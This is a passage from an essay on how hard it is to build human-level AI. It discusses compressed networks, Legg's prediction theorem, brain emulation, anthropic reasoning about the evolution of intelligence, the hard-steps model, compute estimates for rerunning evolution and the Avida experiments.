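Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. In the video game BeamRider, generated networks played almost as well as fully trained ones even at about 3,500-fold compression. Tests with a simulated running cheetah gave some support to Zador's suspicion. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs, whereas those controlled by compressed networks ran normally. But a small network trained on digits did not help a large one learn to recognise clothes, and compression gave the photograph network a better start without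 making it learn faster.

These experiments show that some networks that work well have very short descriptions, which is what Kurzweil's argument requires. They don't show that evolution could find such networks, because every round wrote what the large network had learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do. The networks are also tens of millions of times smaller than a brain, whose wiring would have to be compressed around 600,000-fold if all of it mattered.

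A later experiment by Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, suggests how the number of parameters to train changes as networks grow. Their network had to report whether the last few digits of a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and it gained a new module each time the task became harder. The number of parameters rose steadily with every module when they trained the connections between modules directly, but hardly rose when a generator with three layers of 16 units produced those connections.

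Developers of today's AI systems also start from something small. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program, reproduces the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The program is about 600 lines long (a few tens of kilobytes), though it relies on a large software library. The parameters take up about 250 megabytes at two bytes each. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each they fill a terabyte, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome. Nobody wrote those parameters by hand. Moonshot produced them by training the model on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 60 terabytes of text. The code for Kimi K2 could not generate the model without that text, whereas the small network in Shuvaev's experiments can generate the large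 one by itself.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proved a limit on what a short program can learn from data. Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It may use as much time, memory and data as it likes. The theorem states that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a description length of at most *n* bits, then

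*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where *K*(*p*) is the description length of the predictor and *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long.

The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. The first digit is the opposite of the predictor's first guess. The predictor is then given that digit, the second digit is the opposite of its next guess, and so on for ever. A program that writes this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence's description is at most *c* bits longer than the predictor's. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits, this sequence's description must be longer than *n* bits, and the predictor's must therefore be longer than *n*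 − *c* bits.

The theorem concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some length, so it is weaker evidence against getting a mind from 600 lines of code than it first appears. Legg also shows how much a short predictor can do. A program that always guesses zero will eventually be right about any sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with zeros. A slightly longer program can learn any repeating pattern, including a random string of a billion digits that repeats forever. The description of that sequence is far longer than the program, which gets the missing information from the data.

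Legg shows that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence that can be generated reasonably fast, meaning that some program produces the first *n* digits in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps from some point on. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore need a long predictor. The processes that produce human writing, or what a child sees and hears, are far faster than that, so the theorem does not prevent a short program from acquiring the complexity of a mind from data.

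It does not show how to do so in practice either. Legg's short predictor tries all programs up to a certain length, and guessing the digit after the first hundred would take about 10<sup>60</sup> steps. He also ignores how much data a learner needs. A practical learner must start with some useful tendencies, and nobody has proved how many bits are needed to specify them. In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) hypothesizes that an efficient learner must start with information about its environment that only evolution can supply, and uses 400 million bits as an example for a learner with human abilities. He restricts the hypothesis to learners that nobody teaches, so it does not apply to a network trained on human writing.

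Legg's theorem gives only a minimum length, and a program that meets it may still learn very little. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that nearly all programs for working out whether other programs will ever stop fall far short of the limit their length sets.

Legg also proved that once *n* passes a threshold, probably around 1,000 bits, mathematicians cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence up to *n* bits, even though such predictors exist. He therefore expected that work on very general predictors would at some point have to become mostly experimental. It has, though probably not because of the theorem, since developers are content with a network that does well on the data they care about.

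### How far copying has come

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes between a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal processes. Even a minimal emulation must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses (a connectome), represent different cell types and run on the timescale of nerve impulses.

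The most advanced attempt so far is a simulated fruit fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, wired as in a real fly. Each neuron simply adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total is high enough. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, and none of these movements is prerecorded. But it cannot learn or remember anything, because the model has no rules for changing its connections.

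The fly model supports part of each side's argument. Cannon was right that people can get recognisable behaviour by copying wiring they do not fully understand. But the copy leaves out how the parts change with experience, the sort of knowledge that Allen and Greaves said a scan would miss. It is also hard to tell whether the model works for the same reasons as the fly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that nobody has recorded the entire brain of any animal at the level of single neurons, and names the shortage of such data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

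Brain maps are improving. In September 2026, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners published a map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. The map covers about 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*) and lets researchers compare male and female brains directly. According to the emulation report, faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons are plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

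Larger brains would be much more expensive to map. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. People would then have to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons, which would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so at the same price per neuron the corrections alone would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Better automatic tracing could greatly reduce that cost. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about whether the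 plan is feasible or useful.

### Which premises failed

Two of Allen and Greaves's three pessimistic forecasts have held up so far. Neuroscientists do not have a detailed understanding of human cognition, and nobody is close to copying a human brain. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* describes something very like the complexity brake: as maps of the brain grow, so does the evidence that understanding it takes much more than a map.

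Allen and Greaves were wrong about the remaining route, building an AI from scratch. They assumed that it would need a deep theory of cognition and that the complexity brake would slow it too. Developers have since trained today's leading AI systems without such a theory. Max Schons, who led the emulation report, says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published by the Allen Institute, which Allen founded, that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture. A defender of Allen and Greaves can point out that 2045 is still nineteen years away, but would now have to base the case for a long delay on particular things that trained networks cannot do, rather than on the lack of a theory.

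Zador made a related mistake as late as 2019. He wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, that scaling them up would probably not be enough, and that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match human abilities. Language models have since surpassed four-year-olds in language and reasoning, largely because developers scaled them up, and their architecture owes little to the brain's wiring.

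## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about the difficulty

Evolution produced minds without any theory of how they work, and people have long taken this as evidence that engineers can produce one too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a version from 1976, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and Moravec thought that naturally evolved intelligence should make us just as confident of building our own "in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into two premises and a conclusion:

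1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce AI of at least human level before long.
3. People will therefore produce such an AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop them gets in the way.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries.

This is a strong argument about what is possible. If the brain is a physical mechanism, as Chalmers thinks the evidence suggests, then at least one arrangement of matter has human-level intelligence, and no law of nature forbids it. One example is enough to establish that, however unlikely the example was. But the second premise is also about difficulty, because a search that took engineers a trillion years would not count as "before long". One example is much weaker evidence about difficulty, just as one lottery winner shows that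 winning is possible but not that buying tickets is a good way to make money.

Shulman and Bostrom split Chalmers's second premise into two claims. The first is that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and the second is that whatever is not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. The second claim is plausible because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern people. However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about engineers needs its own evidence, and that someone with enough of this optimism would not need the argument from evolution. The first claim looks obvious but is not, and they spend most of their paper on it.

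### What every observer finds at home

In a hypothetical universe with 10<sup>22</sup> planets that have life, intelligence might evolve on one in ten of them, or on only one in a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>).

| | One planet in ten | One planet in a billion billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with intelligent observers | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10,000 |
| Share of those observers who find that intelligence evolved on their own planet | 100% | 100% |
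| Chance that a probe sent to a random living planet finds intelligence there | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> |

The observers in the right-hand column owe their existence to extraordinary luck, but they could not infer this from the mere fact that they evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only start from places that have observers. The probe avoids this bias. If it landed on a random planet, it would be 10<sup>17</sup> times more likely to find intelligence in the universe where intelligence is common. We did not pick the Earth at random, so we are not in the same position as someone who sent a probe.

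Most other products of evolution do not raise this problem. Shulman's example is sonar, which bats and dolphins use. Intelligent beings could live on a planet without it. We are 90 times as likely to find sonar here if it evolves on 90 per cent of such planets as if it evolves on 1 per cent, so finding it favours the higher figure by that ratio. The same goes for flight, since people would still have been around to think about flying if no animal had ever flown, and this weakens Moravec's comparison.

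### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules:

- **The self-sampling assumption:** you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.
- **The self-indication assumption:** since you exist, you should, other things being equal, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

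They illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, heads and tails were equally likely until you saw your room number. After heads, everyone would have a number that low, but after tails only one person in a hundred would, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. Someone who adds the self-indication assumption starts out thinking tails is a hundred times more likely than heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. The low room number cancels this out, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

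Self-sampling gives the result in the table above. If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so we cannot infer from our existence whether that is common or rare. Self-indication enormously favours the hypothesis that intelligence is common, because there would then be more observers. Suppose intelligence evolves either on most living planets or on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, and we start out undecided. Self-indication would make us about 10<sup>1000</sup> times more confident that it is common than that it is rare. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who accepted this should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one.

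That is a strong conclusion to reach without any fossil evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who starts out giving any probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them should become certain that it does. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find the same problem in a closely related rule. Under that rule, a woman who had spent her whole life in a jail cell could be 99.9 per cent sure, merely because she exists, that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

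Their own proposal takes account of two things: that a particular observer exists, and that she is one of all the observers there are. Suppose there are *N* suitable planets and each has a probability *q* of producing observers. The evidence from her existence then supports each value of *q* in proportion to

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

which is the probability that at least one planet produces observers. With a million planets, this is practically 1 if *q* is one in a thousand, about 0.63 if *q* is one in a million, and only 0.001 if *q* is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of *q* so low that nobody would be likely to exist anywhere, but it does not discriminate among higher values. In the imaginary universe with 10<sup>22</sup> living planets, odds of one in a billion billion pass this test easily.

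I see no way to settle which rule is right from the evidence about evolution. But self-indication makes that evidence nearly irrelevant, so the rest of the case matters only to people who reject self-indication.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved once among our ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved in other animals. Shulman and Bostrom treat convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, as some of the best available evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

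Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without any training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. If getting from a worm to this level took extraordinary luck, we would not expect several animals to have managed it. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* similarly concludes that the Great Filter probably does not lie between the worm and the dolphin. The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops most lifeless matter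 from ending up as a civilisation that spreads through space.

An unlikely step in the evolution of human intelligence could still lie before the worm or after the dolphin. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very unlikely to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The animals are not fully independent trials either, because birds and mammals have long competed on land. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human level, just as improving a chess program's play could not make it a general intelligence.

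The gap between these animals and people is harder to assess, because only one living species has crossed it. Inference's *a lonely universe* calls human-like intelligence "species-specific" and takes this as strong evidence that we should not expect to find it elsewhere. But the first species to build a technological civilisation may prevent others from doing so. Humans have filled the role of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, so we might well be the only species to have crossed the gap even if crossing it were easy.

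### Carter's hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events provide other evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce observers should be close to the lifetime of a star, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics. The evolutionary time was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so most planets run out of time and observers are rare. On the few planets where observers evolve, they must do so before their star makes the planet uninhabitable, and will often do so fairly late.

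Carter explained the long delay by "hard steps", necessary events that each typically take longer than the time available. Hanson illustrated them with a burglar who has an hour to open five locks in sequence by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about burglars who succeed. In one such success, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, even though one was a hundred times harder than another. Even a lock that would take a million years on average would open in about a quarter of an hour when the burglar succeeds. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard each step was from its timing.

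It does say something about how many there were. A hard step has a small chance of happening in any given period, so its chance of having happened by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*. For *n* hard steps in a row, the chance is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period of length *T*, the share that have succeeded by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>. On more recent estimates, the Earth will stay habitable for only about another 1.1 billion years, which means that we arrived about four-fifths of the way through:

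| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that would succeed as early as the Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom put the number of hard steps at fewer than eight. This limit is rough, since a result with a 21 per cent chance is unremarkable, but the model does exclude hundreds of lucky breakthroughs in a row. Carter first proposed one or two hard steps, when he expected the Earth to last as long as the Sun, and later revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

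In the model, hard steps are also spaced fairly evenly over time, so it is very unlikely that two occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, though one is quite possible. With seven hard steps in all, the chance of two is below 1 per cent. Shulman concludes that AI as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee might give little warning of human-level AI, because computer designers do not have to repeat the early steps, such as the origin of many-celled animals.

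Humans could have been lucky in a way that the timing would not show. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on nearly every living planet, but most are of a type that can never support human-level intelligence, and whichever type comes first crowds out the rest. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence. On the rare planet with the right type, evolution would follow an ordinary schedule, so its inhabitants could not tell from the timing how lucky they had been.

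### Luck or oxygen

Carter could not think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed if intelligence evolves easily, but Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that the Earth was unfit for humans until recently. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until 420 to 400 million years ago. It has therefore been breathable for only the last 9 per cent or so of the planet's history. Fire needs more oxygen, about 88 per cent of today's level. On this account, humans arrived late because photosynthesis took so long to raise the oxygen level, and no evolutionary step had to be improbable.

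Mills and colleagues also question whether the usual candidates for hard steps were as exceptional as they look. These are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each appears to have happened only once, but improbability is not the only possible explanation. Rival lineages may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first lineage to succeed may have left no room for others. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis from bacteria about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them.

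If oxygen did determine when the final stage began, Carter's formula can be applied to that stage alone. Humans arrived about 400 million years into a period of roughly 1.5 billion years, or 27 per cent of the way through. With one hard step in that period, 27 per cent of successful planets would produce intelligence that early. With two it would be 7 per cent, and with three, 2 per cent. The oxygen account therefore removes Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is hard to evolve, and makes hard steps between the first land animals and us less likely.

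Mills and colleagues propose to test the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted, by looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If they are right, oxygen should be common there. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend a version of the model with two main obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language, close to the two Carter originally suggested. In both cases, they argue, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. They present this as a conjecture. If they are right about language, it was a serious obstacle for evolution but not for the developers of today's AI, who could train their systems on text people had already written.

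Researchers also disagree about how readily life starts. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) puts the odds that life starts quickly on planets like ours at about 13 to 1, if the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, as a recent estimate suggests. The oldest fossils alone would give odds of only 3.8 to 1. In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) argues that our existence alone favours a quick start by more than 10 to 1, despite the selection effect. Brewer and colleagues think pessimistic answers remain possible even with the early date. This disagreement matters little for building an AI, because a computer does not need to be alive.

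### An intractable design and a lucky planet

An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, turns the selection effect into an argument that AI may be out of reach. Its author thinks there is a significant probability that nobody can design a general intelligence from scratch, and reasons roughly like this:

- A general intelligence would be a "magic wand", since anyone who had one could hand it every other problem. Mathematics tends to rule out such universal solutions, and NP-hard problems seem to be difficult for a similar reason.
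- The work needed to find a highly intelligent program therefore probably grows exponentially with the program's length.
- Evolution had limited resources too, so its chance of success must have been minute. In an infinite universe it succeeds somewhere anyway, and we are bound to find ourselves in such a place.

The author fits this to the fossil record by dividing intelligence into an "easy" module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a "hard" module, which it cannot. The hard module appeared by luck in an ancestor that resembled a chimpanzee. Natural selection then quickly adapted the easy module to it, producing *Homo sapiens*. Engineers could improve the easy module but would have to copy the hard one from the human brain, probably in a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

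The timing doesn't support the story, because it is as consistent with no hard step since the human lineage split from chimpanzees as it is with one. A commenter objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness and problem solving, and the author admitted not being very confident about where the step was.

The link with NP-hardness is weaker still, because it is an analogy about how difficulty grows, whereas a builder needs only one program that is intelligent enough. The author conceded that human-level AI might be feasible with practical resources even if the conjecture is true. Another commenter found a technical problem with the essay's measure of difficulty, which is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. A search that took 2<sup>100</sup> years would add only about 160 bits to this measure, less than it takes to write down a large search problem, so the measure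 is a poor guide to whether a search is feasible.

The essay has also fared badly as a forecast. Networks trained on human writing are far more general than the narrow programs the author exempted from the argument, and nobody had to extract a module from the brain to build them. A defender could reply, as Loosemore's could, that the human mind still entered these networks through the writing. But that reply gives up the essay's main practical claim, that engineers would have to reverse engineer the brain. Today's leading systems cannot serve as a test of the rest of the argument, because refuting it would take a general intelligence built without learning from human brains or human writing.

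### What the argument is still good for

Shulman distinguished evidence about how hard the problems of AI are, which evolution might supply, from evidence about how good people are at solving them. When Chalmers wrote in 2010, there was little evidence of the second kind. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. People who wanted to know whether human-level AI was feasible had good reason to study octopus intelligence. They can now study AI systems instead, and no selection effect guarantees that those systems would work.

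*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still discusses the older argument and repeats Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple" it. That conclusion seems right but modest. On the self-sampling assumption, the evidence counts against the view that intelligence required a long series of lucky accidents, and against great difficulty in getting from the intelligence of a worm to that of a crow. It leaves open whether nervous systems, or the last step to human intelligence, needed a great deal of luck.

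The success of trained networks also does not settle how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence. Intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still be fairly easy to build for an intelligent species with computers and a vast written record. Evolution is still the only known process to have produced general intelligence with no earlier intelligence to learn from, and anyone who hopes to do the same on a computer still needs to know how much of its success was luck.

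## Repeating evolution inside a computer

Someone who cannot design a mind could still try to repeat the process that made the first ones. Shulman and Bostrom set this out as a separate argument. If evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, and computers will soon be able to do as much varying and selecting as evolution did, then evolutionary programs will soon produce something as intelligent as people. The builder would need a great deal of computing power but would not have to understand minds.

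### How much computing evolution did

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the amount by counting neurons. They assumed that the world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10<sup>5</sup>. This is generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. The product is 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Humans add little to the total, because fewer than ten million were alive at any time before farming began, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.

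A billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, is about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons for that long means simulating one neuron for one second about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> times. The number of arithmetic operations then depends on how much detail goes into each neuron:

| Type of simulation | Operations per neuron per second | Total for a billion years |
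|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second to finish the job in a year. The top of the range matches the table, but the bottom looks like an error, since even their least demanding model would need about 10<sup>34</sup>.

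Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counted worms instead. (TAI is "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The calculation goes like this:

- Between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, and that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at once.
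- The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. If each is active roughly once a second, the worm performs about 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second.
- All the animals together therefore performed about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second.
- Neurons appeared some 600 million years ago, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.
- The total is 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

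This is about 3,000 times less than the figure from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs for very simple neurons. Cotra assumes about thirty times fewer neurons in total across the worms, about thirty times fewer operations per neuron, and about a third as many seconds. None of these choices is obviously wrong, so 10<sup>41</sup> is best read as near the low end of a very wide range.

The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Cotra's figure of 10<sup>41</sup> is 200 trillion times larger. Developers of other leading models often keep their totals secret, but even a run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would be 200 billion times too small. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a site called Colossus 2 to more than double that monthly number by the end of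 2026. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a data centre that could do it fifty times a month would need about eight trillion years to reach 10<sup>41</sup>.

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take only about twenty years to get from the computation used for Grok 4 to 10<sup>41</sup>. But much of the growth has come from spending more money, and nobody can multiply their spending every year for two decades. Shulman and Bostrom thought in 2012 that better hardware alone would not be enough, even after another century of Moore's Law.

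Cotra's report gave a probability of about 80 per cent that training a transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take less computation than evolution had used, 10 per cent that it would take about as much, and 10 per cent that it would take more.

### Savings and extra costs

Natural selection is an inefficient way to look for intelligence, because it favours whatever leaves the most surviving offspring. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous place it may die before it benefits from its cleverness. Much of the selection in our past also acted on other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. A programmer could avoid much of this waste and test candidates in much less time than an animal's lifetime.

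Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save. They wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a range too wide to be much use to someone trying to build such a system. Cutting Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude leaves two billion times the computation that went into Grok 4, while cutting it by 25 leaves only what a single AI chip can do in a few seconds.

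Cotra had more direct evidence from AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*. Training took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which all the animals in the estimate would together have performed in less than a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. It plays far better than that suggests, so engineers can evidently produce particular skills with relatively little computation. However, AlphaStar had an advantage those animals lacked, because it began by imitating human players.

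The largest additional demand for computation could come from simulating the animals' environment, which natural evolution did not require. If the environment gets as much computation as the neurons, 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, that is about 20 billion operations a second for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Each patch of ten metres by ten would have roughly the power of a good graphics card. This might be plenty for creatures the size of a dog, but it leaves only 10,000 operations a second for the surroundings of each worm, which would not allow much realism.

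*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Janvi, 2024) collects other people's estimates of how many operations it would take to repeat evolution. The total would be about 10<sup>41</sup> with an environment that takes little computation to simulate, and 10<sup>60</sup> with a simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules. Another estimate, 10<sup>45</sup>, assumes that all the energy the Earth received from the Sun went into operations that each used the least energy physics allows. Janvi objected that living things are nowhere near that efficient and, using the efficiency of the human body instead, proposed an upper limit of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>. I don't think that limit holds. It may limit how much computing went on in nature, but a digital computer could need far more operations to imitate a stream or a handful of soil, which behave as they do without computing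 anything.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. They suggested an artificial one that favours abstract reasoning over fast reflexes. They also considered giving the candidates robot bodies to avoid simulating physics. But the robots could only learn at the speed of the real world, so repeating the important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

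Luck could also increase the computation required. Because of the observation selection effect, we cannot tell from our own existence how many planets like ours failed to produce intelligence. If only one in a million succeeds, a programmer should expect to need about a million reruns, or 10<sup>47</sup> operations, the highest of the figures for luck that Janvi lists.

### What it takes to evolve a complex function

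A literal rerun is therefore out of reach, and the practical question is how much artificial evolution can do on a small budget. Most evolutionary programs work in a loop:

1. Start with a population of candidates, such as programs or neural networks.
2. Make copies of them with random changes, and perhaps combine parts of two candidates.
3. Run each new candidate and give it a score, called its fitness.
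4. Keep the candidates with better scores, discard most of the others, and go back to step 2.

Hillis evolved his sorting programs this way. The programmer has to be able to recognise a good result but does not have to know how to produce one.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a system called Avida to find out what such a loop needs to produce something complicated. Avida's candidates are short programs that copy themselves imperfectly. About one instruction in 400 comes out wrong, and an instruction is occasionally added or lost. Each population had 3,600 programs, and every new program replaced an old one. A program that performed a logical function on the numbers in its environment got extra processor time, which let it copy itself faster.

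The hardest of the nine functions that could earn extra time was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a one wherever they match and a zero elsewhere. The only logical operation among Avida's 26 instructions is NAND, which outputs a zero where both inputs are one and a one elsewhere. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus other instructions to move the numbers around. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions, and there are about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible programs of that length. The ancestor of every population could copy itself but could not perform any of the nine functions.

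The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and most of the others, with one or two simpler ones left out | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed because a program that could do half of what EQU requires had no advantage over one that could do nothing. They tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, more than the 12.2 million tried where all nine functions earned a reward. No particular simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two the researchers left out. But every lineage that evolved EQU could already perform at least four of the simpler functions.

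Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step immediately before EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the finished program, EQU disappeared. The new function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of these also served simpler functions. A programmer who saw only the finished program would have had trouble working out how to reach it in small steps.

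Some readers might complain that the researchers rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues replied that the theory of evolution requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer for a biologist, but an engineer who wants to evolve a mind has a harder problem. The Avida researchers knew in advance that EQU can be built out of simpler logic functions, and nobody has a similar list of building blocks for intelligence.

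### When a measure of progress misleads

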